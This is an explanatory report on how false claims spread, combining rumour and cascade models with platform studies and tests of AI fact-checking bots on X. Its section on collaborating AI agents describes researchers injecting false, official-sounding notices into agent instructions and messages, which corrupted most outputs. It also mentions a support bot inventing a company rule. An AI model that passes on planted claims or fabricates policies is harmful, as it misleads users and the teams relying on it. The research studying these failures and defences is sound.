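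But open sharing also has a weakness. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents, which are simple models of people rather than AI agents, trying to find out which of two answers is true. Each starts with one piece of evidence, which may be misleading, and knows how reliable it is. The agents then meet and pass on up to a fixed number of their best pieces, choosing evidence for each answer in proportion to how strongly they believe that answer. They never lie, and they update their beliefs perfectly. The researchers varied how many pieces an agent could pass on at each meeting and how strongly agents preferred to meet others who already agreed with them (homophily).

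University of Groningen's *How a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas* (2026) models agents who share observations with one another. When agents could share a lot, they all converged on the truth if they mixed freely, but split into opposed camps if they preferred like-minded company (homophily). The paper illustrates the mechanism with rain. Agents who think it is raining mostly meet others who think so, exchange observations of rain, and grow more certain. Agents who began with the wrong belief fared worst. For them, the harm from homophily was nearly three times as large as the benefit from being able to share more, while for those who began with the right belief, the benefit was larger than the harm.

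Even in the worst condition, the population usually ended up nearer the truth than it began, and across all conditions more sharing helped it on average. But the agents learned less than they could have if they had mixed more or, where like-minded agents mostly met each other, shared less. Stein and colleagues call the work a thought experiment. All the misleading evidence in it arises by chance, so it doesn't model a bot fabricating a claim.

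One proposal is for platforms to consider limiting how much people share. This is hard to apply to a false company rule, because a limit could also slow the denial. Who meets whom does seem relevant. A thread about login trouble attracts people who have login trouble, and their observations will tend to support the same conclusion.

### Rumours that become old news

A branching process assumes an unlimited supply of people who haven't heard the claim. In 1964, the statisticians Daryl Daley and David Kendall proposed a model for a closed community, in which people also lose interest. It has three groups: people who have not heard the rumour, spreaders, and people who have heard it and stopped repeating it. People meet at random. When a spreader meets someone who hasn't heard the rumour, that person becomes a spreader too. A spreader who meets someone who has already heard it decides it is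 old news and stops, so when two spreaders meet, both stop.

Let x be the share of people who have not heard the rumour and y the share who are spreading it. New spreaders appear at the rate xy. Spreaders stop when they contact someone who already knows the rumour, which happens at the rate y(1 − x). The share of spreaders therefore changes at the rate y(2x − 1), so it grows while more than half the community has not heard the rumour. For one initial spreader in a large community, the equations give y = 2(1 − x) + ln x. The rumour ends when y returns to zero, at x ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of the community never hears it.

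That figure doesn't depend on how often people meet, because more frequent meetings make the rumour both spread and go stale faster. When the number of spreaders peaks, half the community has heard the rumour and 31% are spreading it. Another 30% will hear it later, as the number of spreaders falls. If a company says nothing because interest in a false claim is dropping, many more people may still hear it.

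The 20% figure assumes that everyone who hears the rumour starts spreading it. If only half of them do, 42% of the community never hears it. If only a tenth do, the figure is 82%. In both cases the rumour still takes off, because the first spreaders keep going until they meet people who already know it. The model therefore has no equivalent of R falling below 1. It describes what happens after a claim has caught on in one community, but it explains poorly why many fabrications never do.

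People in this model stop spreading the rumour because it is old, and nobody learns that it is false. The 80% who heard it could all still believe it after everyone stops talking about it. Kertész and colleagues note that later rumour models add scepticism, forgetting and repeated contact, which supply some of what this model leaves out. The model also assumes that people tire of a story by meeting others who know it. That is doubtful online, where a popular thread stays visible to newcomers long after its regular readers have moved on.

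### One customer's threshold

Cancelling a subscription is a bigger step than repeating a claim, and many people first look at what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard model of this in 1978, with a riot as his main example. The model also applies to 100 customers who read about an invented rule. Each customer has a threshold, which is the number of others who must cancel before they do. If one customer has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99, the first cancellation triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all 100 customers leave.

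If the customer who needed to see one cancellation instead needs to see two, the first customer still cancels, but nobody else does, because nobody is left who will act after only one cancellation. The average threshold has gone from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would describe a mass revolt in the first case and a lone complainer in the second, although 99 of the 100 customers are the same.

The jump doesn't depend on the example's artificially neat list. It also occurs when the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the process stops at about six cancellations, but with 12.3, almost everyone cancels. So the size of a wave of cancellations is weak evidence of how angry the typical customer was or how convincing the false statement was.

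This means the first few customers matter far more to the company than later ones. A quick refund or explanation that raises one early customer's threshold might prevent a hundred cancellations, while the same response an hour later would prevent only one. But the company can't know in advance which customer that will be.

Rioters in Granovetter's model see what others do, but readers of a public thread usually see people announce cancellations rather than make them. Typing "cancelling today" takes no effort, and nobody can check whether it's true. A handful of people who never follow through can still push others past their thresholds, so the first customer who really cancels may be copying people who only said they would.

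In Granovetter's model, each person can see everyone else in the crowd. In most social networks people see only their own contacts, so the spread depends on how those contacts are arranged. Kertész and colleagues distinguish simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, from complex contagion, in which people need several. Damon Centola and Michael Macy showed in 2007 that a single link between distant groups spreads news well but does little to spread a costly action, because the people at the far end see only one person acting. Complex contagion needs several links between the groups.

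One Cursor customer could therefore bring the claim about the login rule into a company's internal chat alone, but his cancellation might not persuade anyone there to cancel. This suggests that a false statement will usually spread further than the action it provokes. The difference matters less on Reddit, where all readers of a thread see the same comments and a newcomer can find ten people announcing cancellations.

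Duncan Watts's related 2002 model defines each person's threshold as a fraction of their contacts. If everyone acts once 18% of their contacts have, someone with five contacts needs to see one of them act, someone with six needs two, and someone with 50 needs nine. Well-connected people are therefore hard to influence. A small start can grow into a very large cascade only if enough people who would act after a single example are connected to one another. Most starts fail, and the rare one that succeeds looks much like the others at the beginning.

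### Errors among collaborating AI agents

AI agents also pass claims to one another, and it is much easier to log what they do. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied teams of agents that divide up a task, such as writing software, and read each other's messages. They follow one false claim and let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted it by round t. The update rule is

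sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here β is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim leads a reader to adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The bracket is the chance that at least one of them leads i to adopt the claim. This is a standard epidemic equation with messages in place of infections.

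When few agents hold the claim, it grows if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. ρ is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a coordinator with four workers. It is 0 for a chain in which each agent reads only the one before it, so by this test an error in a chain should never grow. Yet in the experiments the error reached 89% of agents on average in one chain-like system and 100% in another, because it passed down the line one agent at a time, which the test doesn't capture. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

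To fit the equation, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many others repeated it over five rounds. The fitted curves closely matched the counts. When all the agents read one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, so an agent that read four others with the codeword would pick it up about 84% of the time, and almost none dropped it. But agents can repeat a codeword without judging whether anything is true, so the close fit is only weak evidence about how they come to accept a false statement.

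A second experiment used a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six systems tested, every agent came to rely on the notice, including agents whose job was to review the work. In two systems with a coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

The researchers got these figures by putting the notice into an agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. When they instead put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, it affected fewer than 12% of final results in all but one of 18 combinations of system and task. When they worded the claim to sound official, it corrupted at least 85% of results on every type of task in five of the six systems. This matches the cascade example, where a false statement takes over once readers give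 its source more weight than their own evidence.

The paper also reports that late corrections take more work, but it measures this by the amount of erroneous material that had built up before the correction. That amount has to grow with time, so it doesn't show that agents are harder to persuade later on. The results on prevention are more informative. When agents reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% of runs ended without the error. A filter that traced each claim to its source, checked it and sent back false ones raised this to between 89% and 94%. When the filter still checked claims but didn't block false ones, the figure was 3%.

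The form of the equation could describe people too, since exposure to several believers plausibly adds up for them. But the fitted numbers don't transfer, because an agent in these teams receives every message addressed to it and usually has to build on those messages to do its task, while people skim, ignore most of what they see, get bored and ask friends. In the retweet data, people also pay less attention to each account as they follow more of them, which has no counterpart in a team of five agents. The finding about coordinators is the most likely to apply to people, because a moderator's pinned post or a newsletter has a similar position, but that would need testing.

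### The numbers that are missing

None of the four models' main quantities appears to have a published value for statements that AI agents make to the public. Estimating each one would need a different kind of data.

| Model | Stage it fits | Missing number | Data that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process | First post and reshares | Chance that a viewer shares a bot's false statement, compared with the same statement from a person | Platform records of views and shares |
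| Informational cascade | Uptake | How much contrary evidence of their own readers will set aside for a bot's statement | Experiments that vary the named source at random |
| Rumour model | Uptake and decline | How soon people stop repeating the claim, and whether they stop from boredom or disbelief | Dated posts combined with surveys |
| Thresholds | Action | How many cancellations a customer must see before cancelling | Company cancellation records matched to the time of each post |

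All of them also leave out how long one round of sharing takes and how much a denial lowers the chance of sharing or believing. The fall from 1.2 to 0.6 in the first example was a guess. Until someone measures that effect, nobody can calculate how many more people would believe the statement because of a three-hour delay.

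## What platform data show about false claims and late checking

Nobody seems to have measured how often viewers share an AI agent's false statements, but several teams have traced false claims made by people. The best-known study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), covers Twitter, now X, from its start in 2006 to 2017.

### True and false claims on Twitter

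The three MIT researchers began with claims that six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had investigated. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply was answering and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people. The organisations agreed with one another on 95% to 98% of verdicts.

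True claims rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These figures count people who took part in a cascade, since the researchers couldn't see who had only read a tweet.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after allowing for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. In the earlier example of a screenshot with 150 viewers per share, a 70% rise in the percentage of viewers who pass it on, from 0.4% to 0.68%, would lift R from 0.6 to 1.02, just enough for the claim to keep growing. The comparison is loose because the researchers had no count of viewers.

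The researchers suggest that novelty may explain the difference. They compared rumours with tweets that the retweeters had been exposed to over the previous 60 days, and false rumours differed more from that earlier material than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also contained more words linked to surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets. Well-connected accounts don't explain the difference, because people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average. Bots don't explain it either, because they sped up true and false claims about equally.

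If novelty does matter, most fabrications by AI agents may spread less than the false claims in this sample, because they tend to be plausible and unsurprising. For example, a bot that wrongly tells a customer that refunds take 14 days will surprise nobody. Cursor's supposed limit of one device per subscription did surprise people, so it may be an exception.

The sample is biased because it includes a claim only if a fact-checker had investigated it and somebody had posted a link to the fact-check in a reply. To test whether this affected the results, three students checked 13,240 more cascades from 2016 that none of the fact-checking organisations had covered. They agreed on 90% of them, and the results were nearly identical to those from the main sample. But an algorithm had picked out those cascades as rumours, so claims that didn't look like rumours were still left out. An invented login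 rule that people argue over for three hours could easily be missing from both samples.

Most of the 126,000 cascades were also tiny, even though they carried claims that had attracted a fact-checker. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, they had to set aside 84,221 cascades, about two thirds, because they contained no retweets.

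### Bigger cascades, similar shapes

Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false cascades ran deeper than true ones, through longer chains of retweets, and broader, with more people at a single step. This suggested that false claims spread differently from true ones. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) pointed out that larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whether their content is true or false. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape largely disappeared. Shape would therefore be little help in telling a false story from a true one that had reached the same number of people.

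Juul explains why in a talk on this work, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, using a standard epidemic model. Suppose four people end up spreading a claim, including the first poster. The first poster may have passed it directly to the other three (a star), or it may have passed from one person to the next (a line). Either way, three people had to pick up the claim and all four had to stop spreading it. A catchier claim is more likely to grow large, but among cascades of exactly four people, catchiness doesn't change the odds of a line versus a star. In simulations with two levels of catchiness, the differences in shape disappeared when cascades of the same size were compared.

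The method can detect real differences, because when the researchers applied it to petitions, videos, pictures and news on Twitter, cascades of equal size still differed in shape. The most likely explanation for the results on true and false claims is therefore that people pass on false claims more often, but otherwise share both in much the same way.

A platform can't tell from the shape of a young cascade whether the claim is a fabrication. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports Ugander's view that restraining large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share a false claim, such as asking them to consider its accuracy.

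The shapes of the cascades should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, Twitter's data link every retweet to the original post, even if the person saw it through somebody else, so Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer the chains from follower lists and timing. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt more than 40,000 of the cascades under different assumptions, some favouring accounts with many followers and others favouring recent retweets. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically shared less than a fifth of their links. Second, using the same rule to infer the chains for both true and false claims could have hidden real differences between them. The sizes of the cascades don't depend on these inferences, so neither problem affects the finding that false cascades grow larger.

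Facebook records whose reshare button each person clicked. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) covers about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. It uses detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated false. Even compared with posts reshared equally often, the false posts travelled through longer chains. They also spread more slowly, the opposite of the Twitter result.

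González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the spread of false posts mainly from friend to friend to Facebook's own rules. At the time, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false content, but it did not do the same for ordinary users. The researchers couldn't test this explanation directly, though they note that Facebook later extended the policy to users, which would make a test possible.

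False posts on Facebook averaged 682 reshares, against 919 for all posts above the cut-off. But after the researchers controlled for topic and for who started each post, false posts were reshared more than comparable posts. This agrees with the Twitter finding about size, although an earlier Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues found that true rumours averaged more shares than false ones. How a false claim spreads seems to depend more on the platform than on its being false.

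### How long a rumour stays open

People also keep sharing false claims for longer. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that, in a large set of Twitter rumours, false cascades lasted about 150 hours on average and true ones about 72. Sharing can continue after someone has settled whether a claim is true.

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) examines when rumours were settled. Journalists on the team followed nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and a rumour that Prince would play a secret show in Toronto, and picked out 330 threads containing rumours, with 4,842 tweets in all. Where they could, they marked the "resolving tweet" that, in their judgement, established whether the story was true.

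True rumours were typically resolved much faster than false ones, plausibly because a single confirmation settles a true story, while a false one may stay unresolved until somebody can show that nothing happened. In March 2015 Russian president Vladimir Putin did not appear in public for ten days, and rumours of his illness or death lasted until he spoke on the eleventh day.

An invented company rule should be far easier to settle, because the company knows its own rules and can deny the claim as soon as it hears of it. The delay comes from noticing the claim and deciding to answer, which took Cursor about three hours.

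While a rumour was unresolved, users tended to support it, whether it later proved true or false. They became reasonably good at telling true rumours from false ones only after someone had confirmed or debunked the story. Widespread agreement in a thread's first hours is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true, as the informational cascade model predicts. News organisations tended to post statements that sounded certain and came with evidence, but these often turned out to be unverified and gave rise to false rumours. An invented rule sent from an official support address likewise sounds authoritative.

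Zubiaga and colleagues selected only rumours that had reached a minimum number of retweets, from two to 100 depending on the event. Their data therefore mostly exclude unpopular rumours, which may fade without anyone confirming or debunking them.

Kate Starbird and colleagues examined three false rumours that followed the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Zubiaga and colleagues give the ratios of supporting to debunking tweets as 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1, so even in the best case only about one in six of these tweets opposed the rumour. Earlier researchers had hoped that crowds would correct false rumours by themselves. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, one team counted about one debunking tweet for each supporting tweet. Another team reached a similar conclusion about the 2011 riots in England, but warned that the correction could be slow.

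These studies may be consistent with one another. They covered different events, and the ratio depends on when the researchers stop counting, since denials tend to come late. A ratio of tweets is also a poor measure of influence, because one denial from the police may reach more people than 40 tweets from strangers.

### Checks in Reddit threads about AI agents

A more recent study, *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), measures how soon readers ask for evidence in Reddit threads about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It covers 865 threads from 1 January to 6 February 2026. Of these, 448 came from r/moltbook, where people mostly speculate about what agents can do, and 417 from r/openclaw, where they mostly discuss how to set up and debug them.

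The researchers counted a thread as checked when a comment contained a web address or a term from a list that includes "source", "evidence", "proof", "link", "verify", "I checked", "according to" and "here is". They measured the time from the post to the first such comment. They called a thread "high-visibility" if its score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, was in the top quarter for its community.

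Among r/moltbook threads that were ever checked, 27% of the high-visibility ones were checked within an hour, compared with 72% of the others. The median delay was 4.2 hours for high-visibility threads and about 20 minutes for the rest. Shi and DiFranzo call this a "Popularity Paradox".

A thread needed only six points in r/moltbook (the cut-off was 5.25) or three in r/openclaw to count as "high-visibility." By comparison, the Hacker News post about Cursor received 1,511 points. The two communities also averaged only about two comments per thread, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of people are reading.

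The percentages also leave out most of the threads. Only 37 high-visibility threads and 54 others in r/moltbook were ever checked. Converting the percentages back into counts, and including the unchecked threads, gives a different picture:

| r/moltbook threads with a check | Within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-visibility (112 threads) | 10 (9%) | 21 (19%) | 30 (27%) | 37 (33%) |
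| Others (336 threads) | 39 (12%) | 47 (14%) | 50 (15%) | 54 (16%) |

After one hour, 9% of the popular threads contained a check, such as a request for evidence, compared with 12% of the unpopular ones. With so few threads, that gap could easily be chance. By six hours the popular threads were ahead, and after a day they were almost twice as likely as the unpopular ones to contain a check.

The difference between the median delays is too large to be chance, but thread length could produce much of it. Suppose one comment in ten contains a keyword, however popular the thread is. A thread that gets two comments in its first half hour and then dies has a 19% chance of a check, and any check must come within that half hour. A thread that gets 20 comments spread evenly over a day has an 88% chance, and its first check typically comes around the sixth comment, about seven hours in. The popular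 thread's first check comes later even though its readers are just as sceptical. Ruling this out would require comparing threads with similar numbers of comments, and the researchers fitted no model that does so.

Early checks could also have caused the low scores. The scores come from the end of the collection period, so a quick and convincing check may have stopped people upvoting a thread and left it in the low group. If so, the pattern would be a sign that early checks work.

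The keyword search may also miscount checks. In a software community, it matches phrases such as "open source" and "here is my config file". A post that cites evidence in its own text doesn't count as checked, because the researchers searched only the comments. They reviewed a sample of up to 25 matches in each community by hand, but they acknowledge that the keyword list misses sarcasm and technical disagreement.

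The pattern in r/openclaw is weaker. High-visibility threads were again more likely to be checked, 54% against 35%, but the median delay was 0.00 hours in both groups. That rounded figure means under 18 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to read a post and ask for a source. An automatic welcome message containing a link would produce this result, though nobody has confirmed that one did. The delays differ only among the slower threads. The slowest quarter of checked high-visibility threads waited about four hours or more, compared with about five minutes or more for the slowest quarter of the other checked threads.

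Shi and DiFranzo suggest that the delay allows "narrative lock-in", in which early unverified claims become shared belief before anyone asks for evidence. They did not measure this, as they had no data on what readers believed and did not assess whether any claim in the threads was true. They say they are not claiming that popularity causes less scrutiny, and they propose an experiment that would separately vary a thread's apparent popularity and the timing of the check.

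### AI images on Reddit

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) ask whether AI-generated content spreads further. They grouped 5,660 posts from five subreddits, including r/conspiracy, r/politics and r/deepfakes, into 1,804 cascades, mostly by matching image addresses and crossposts. Cascades labelled as both misinformation and AI-generated averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for those labelled only as misinformation, 5.1 for those labelled only as AI-generated, and 2.3 for those with neither label.

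These results depend on labels assigned by software. One classifier judged whether a post was misinformation, and it agreed with human reviewers on 79.5% of a sample of 100 titles. Another judged whether the image was AI-generated, and it was right on 91% of 109 test images. Even at that accuracy, if only 5% of the images on a forum are AI-generated and the classifier makes errors at the same rate on both kinds, about two thirds of the images it flags will be real.

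Large cascades may also collect labels because they are large. Reposts of an image can have different titles, so an image posted 27 times gives the misinformation classifier many more chances to flag a post than one posted twice. If one flagged post was enough to label a whole cascade, larger cascades would be labeled more often even if misinformation did not spread further. The same problem affects the study's finding that the number of flagged posts in a cascade is among the best predictors of its spread.

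The reported depths add no information beyond the sizes. In all four groups the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single line. This happened because the researchers linked each post that wasn't an explicit crosspost to the matching post just before it in time. Two people who independently posted the same picture a year apart would therefore appear as a chain. The cascades with both labels lasted 13,848 hours on average, or about 19 months, which looks more like people repeatedly rediscovering an image than a rumour spreading.

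Scores for individual posts show a different pattern. Posts labelled only as AI-generated averaged 1,809, compared with 6,321 for posts with neither label and 35,567 for those labelled only as misinformation. Posts with both labels averaged 22,991. These results from Chauhan and colleagues therefore offer little support for the idea that AI origin by itself makes a claim spread. The study is also limited to pictures that people chose to post, which differ from a bot's false answer in both origin and purpose.

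### What sharing data leave out

Researchers sometimes infer belief from sharing. For *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) collected nearly 15 million posts from Truth Social, the platform owned by Donald Trump's media company, and identified just under 100,000 that repeated false election rumours. The more often users had been exposed to a rumour, the more likely they were to share it. Casanova and Alvarez read this as evidence that repetition strengthens belief, an effect psychologists have found in experiments.

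The data fit other explanations equally well. Someone who sees a rumour from ten accounts has usually chosen to follow accounts that post such things, and may have been more willing to share it from the start. A rumour that keeps appearing also becomes a topic of conversation, and people may join in without having decided whether they believe it.

Most people who read a post don't share it, so they don't appear in sharing data. On Facebook, posts with fewer than 100 reshares drew about 45% of all views of reshared posts, so a claim that few people passed on could still have a large audience. Even a complete record of views would not show which readers believed the claim.

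Researchers usually find out what people believe by asking them, as they did after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Zubiaga and colleagues, summarising Gordon Allport's 1947 work, report that 69% of a group of students believed the losses were greater than officials had admitted. President Roosevelt then addressed the rumours, and five days after the first survey, 46% of an equivalent group believed this.

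## AI answers in public threads on X

On X, an AI agent's answer is a post, so researchers can count the answers, time them and see how many people viewed them. A user who doubts a post replies with something like "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot that X added to its threads in March 2025, answers in the same thread. Perplexity's reply bot does the same. People made most of the claims that the agents are asked to check, but the verdict is the agent's own statement, and a wrong verdict can start or strengthen a rumour.

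Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all the English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. The newest version of the paper, from September 2026, has 1,555,275 requests, or about 6,400 a day, mostly about politics, economics and current events. The February 2026 version had 1,671,841, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported almost 1.4 million from an early version.

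Demand has probably grown since then. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10% random sample of the replies to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies roughly 8,000 a day from those four phrases alone. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the queries, and it classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question, because people also tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post.

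### How often the verdicts are wrong

In the newest version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compare Grok 3, by now an older model, with three professional fact-checkers they hired to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another only 59.3% of the time, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean Grok was wrong.

Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker judges it correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.593 gives a p of about 0.72. A bot that never made a mistake would therefore agree with a fact-checker only 72% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a bot that agrees with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time is right about 68% of the time. These figures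 are rough because many posts are partly true, and two people who disagree about such a post may both be partly right.

The February version reported a larger gap. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a difference the researchers reported as statistically significant. In the newest version the gap is 1.4 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 188 posts. However, the two comparisons may not measure quite the same thing. The February figure was for the bot's replies on X, and in that version Grok did better when the researchers queried it directly through its programming interface. If the newer figure comes from direct queries, it overstates how well the bot does in threads.

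Comparing the two bots' ratings also gives a check on their accuracy that doesn't depend on human judgement. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate on those posts was at least 6.8%. If that rate held for all 1.5 million requests, the bots gave more than 100,000 wrong verdicts in eight months. The true number could be lower, because posts that attract both bots are probably more contentious than most, or higher, because the bots can make the same mistake.

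Wack and Warren ran a similar check on Grok's answers from early 2026. They gave a sample of 600 queries to one of Perplexity's search-based models. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

The first version of Renault and colleagues' paper found that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Some of those ratings were probably not errors. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had rated true and found that 37% objected to the framing, missing context or a side detail rather than the central claim.

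Errors seem to cluster in breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok's verifications were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists false answers about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, and notes that X's own head of product has corrected the bot in public. Grok's replies about the Kirk shooting fit this pattern. In the first hours of an event, reliable reports are scarce, and a bot that searches for evidence finds mostly other people's guesses. People also most want answers in those hours, so the bot gets many requests when it is least reliable.

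Even so, Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across all its answers and may be improving. The well-known failures often involve pictures and videos, but in Wack and Warren's sample only 5% of the answered queries were about whether an image or video was authentic, while nearly 90% were about whether a claim was true.

### Tests that use difficult claims

The error rates in headlines mostly come from tests with hand-picked questions. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gave rates of 18% for August 2024 and 35% for August 2025. NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026, but its public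 summary of that round gives no overall rate.

The most recent test is better documented. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including Grok, which on average debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The remaining answers included muddled ones as well as complete failures.

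NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, counting a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the narratives.

| Test | Who chose the claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | NewsGuard, from false claims in the news | 11 chatbots repeated the falsehood more than 28% of the time |
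| Forum AI, reported May 2026 | The researchers, on elections, healthcare, foreign affairs and other topics | Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | NewsGuard, from state-backed false narratives | Six chatbots failed to debunk the narrative about a quarter of the time |
| Wack and Warren, posts from early 2026 | X users who queried the posts | A second model disputed 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" ones |

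In the Forum AI figure from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), an answer counts as faulty if it contains any factual error, a stricter test than whether the verdict was right.

The first three rows don't give the error rate for ordinary answers. Google reasonably objected that the queries in NPR's test are rare. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 25% of questions about state-backed falsehoods and 5% of all others, and one question in 50 is about a state-backed falsehood. Its overall error rate would be 5.4%, while a test using only state-backed falsehoods would measure 25%. Both figures would be correct, but the 25% figure would be more useful to someone who has just seen propaganda.

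In these tests, a chatbot that blames Ukraine for shelling its own monastery has usually found that story on the web. A high failure rate on planted claims is therefore good evidence that chatbots can repeat rumours, but weak evidence of how often they create them.

### What a verdict does to belief

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

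The source's name also mattered. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it, whereas Perplexity's fact-checks produced no such split. The users of the two bots differ in the same way. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. (Users from both parties mostly direct their requests at Republicans' posts, which both bots also rate inaccurate more often.)

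If a correct verdict from a bot can move people towards the truth, a wrong one can presumably move them away from it, because readers usually can't tell which verdicts are wrong. The size of that effect is harder to guess. A wrong verdict sometimes contradicts what the reader already knows, and under the informational cascade model, people then follow the bot only if they trust it more than their own evidence. The partisan split suggests that this trust varies a lot between readers, so a false answer from Grok may convince one side of an audience and put off the other.

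The participants in the experiment also had no stake in the exchange, while people who question an AI on X often do. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent is not trying to learn the answer, and can leave it out of the argument if it doesn't help them.

### Faster than Community Notes, with fewer sources

Speed is the bots' clearest advantage. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Wack and Warren also matched the queried posts with X's public Community Notes records. Among the 968 posts that displayed a note when the pair collected the data, the median note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first query, and only 55 had a note on display before anyone asked Grok.

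The 59-second figure overstates the bot's advantage because the bot answers only when someone asks. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first 12 weeks on X. The median reply took 2.7 minutes, but the median request for verification came about six hours after the post it questioned. The first helpful note took a median of 21 hours, so Grok was still about 15 hours ahead. But if shares of a false post double every hour, they multiply by 64 in six hours. Most of the delay comes before anyone asks, so a faster bot can't shorten it.

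Grok also covers far more posts than Community Notes does. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Grok had given about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note.

Those answers contain less evidence than a note, whose writer is supposed to link to sources. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Readers who want to check most of these answers have to find the sources themselves. Even when an AI answer cites a source, the source may not support the claim. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine of the individual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources, and a small fraction of those contained fabrications.

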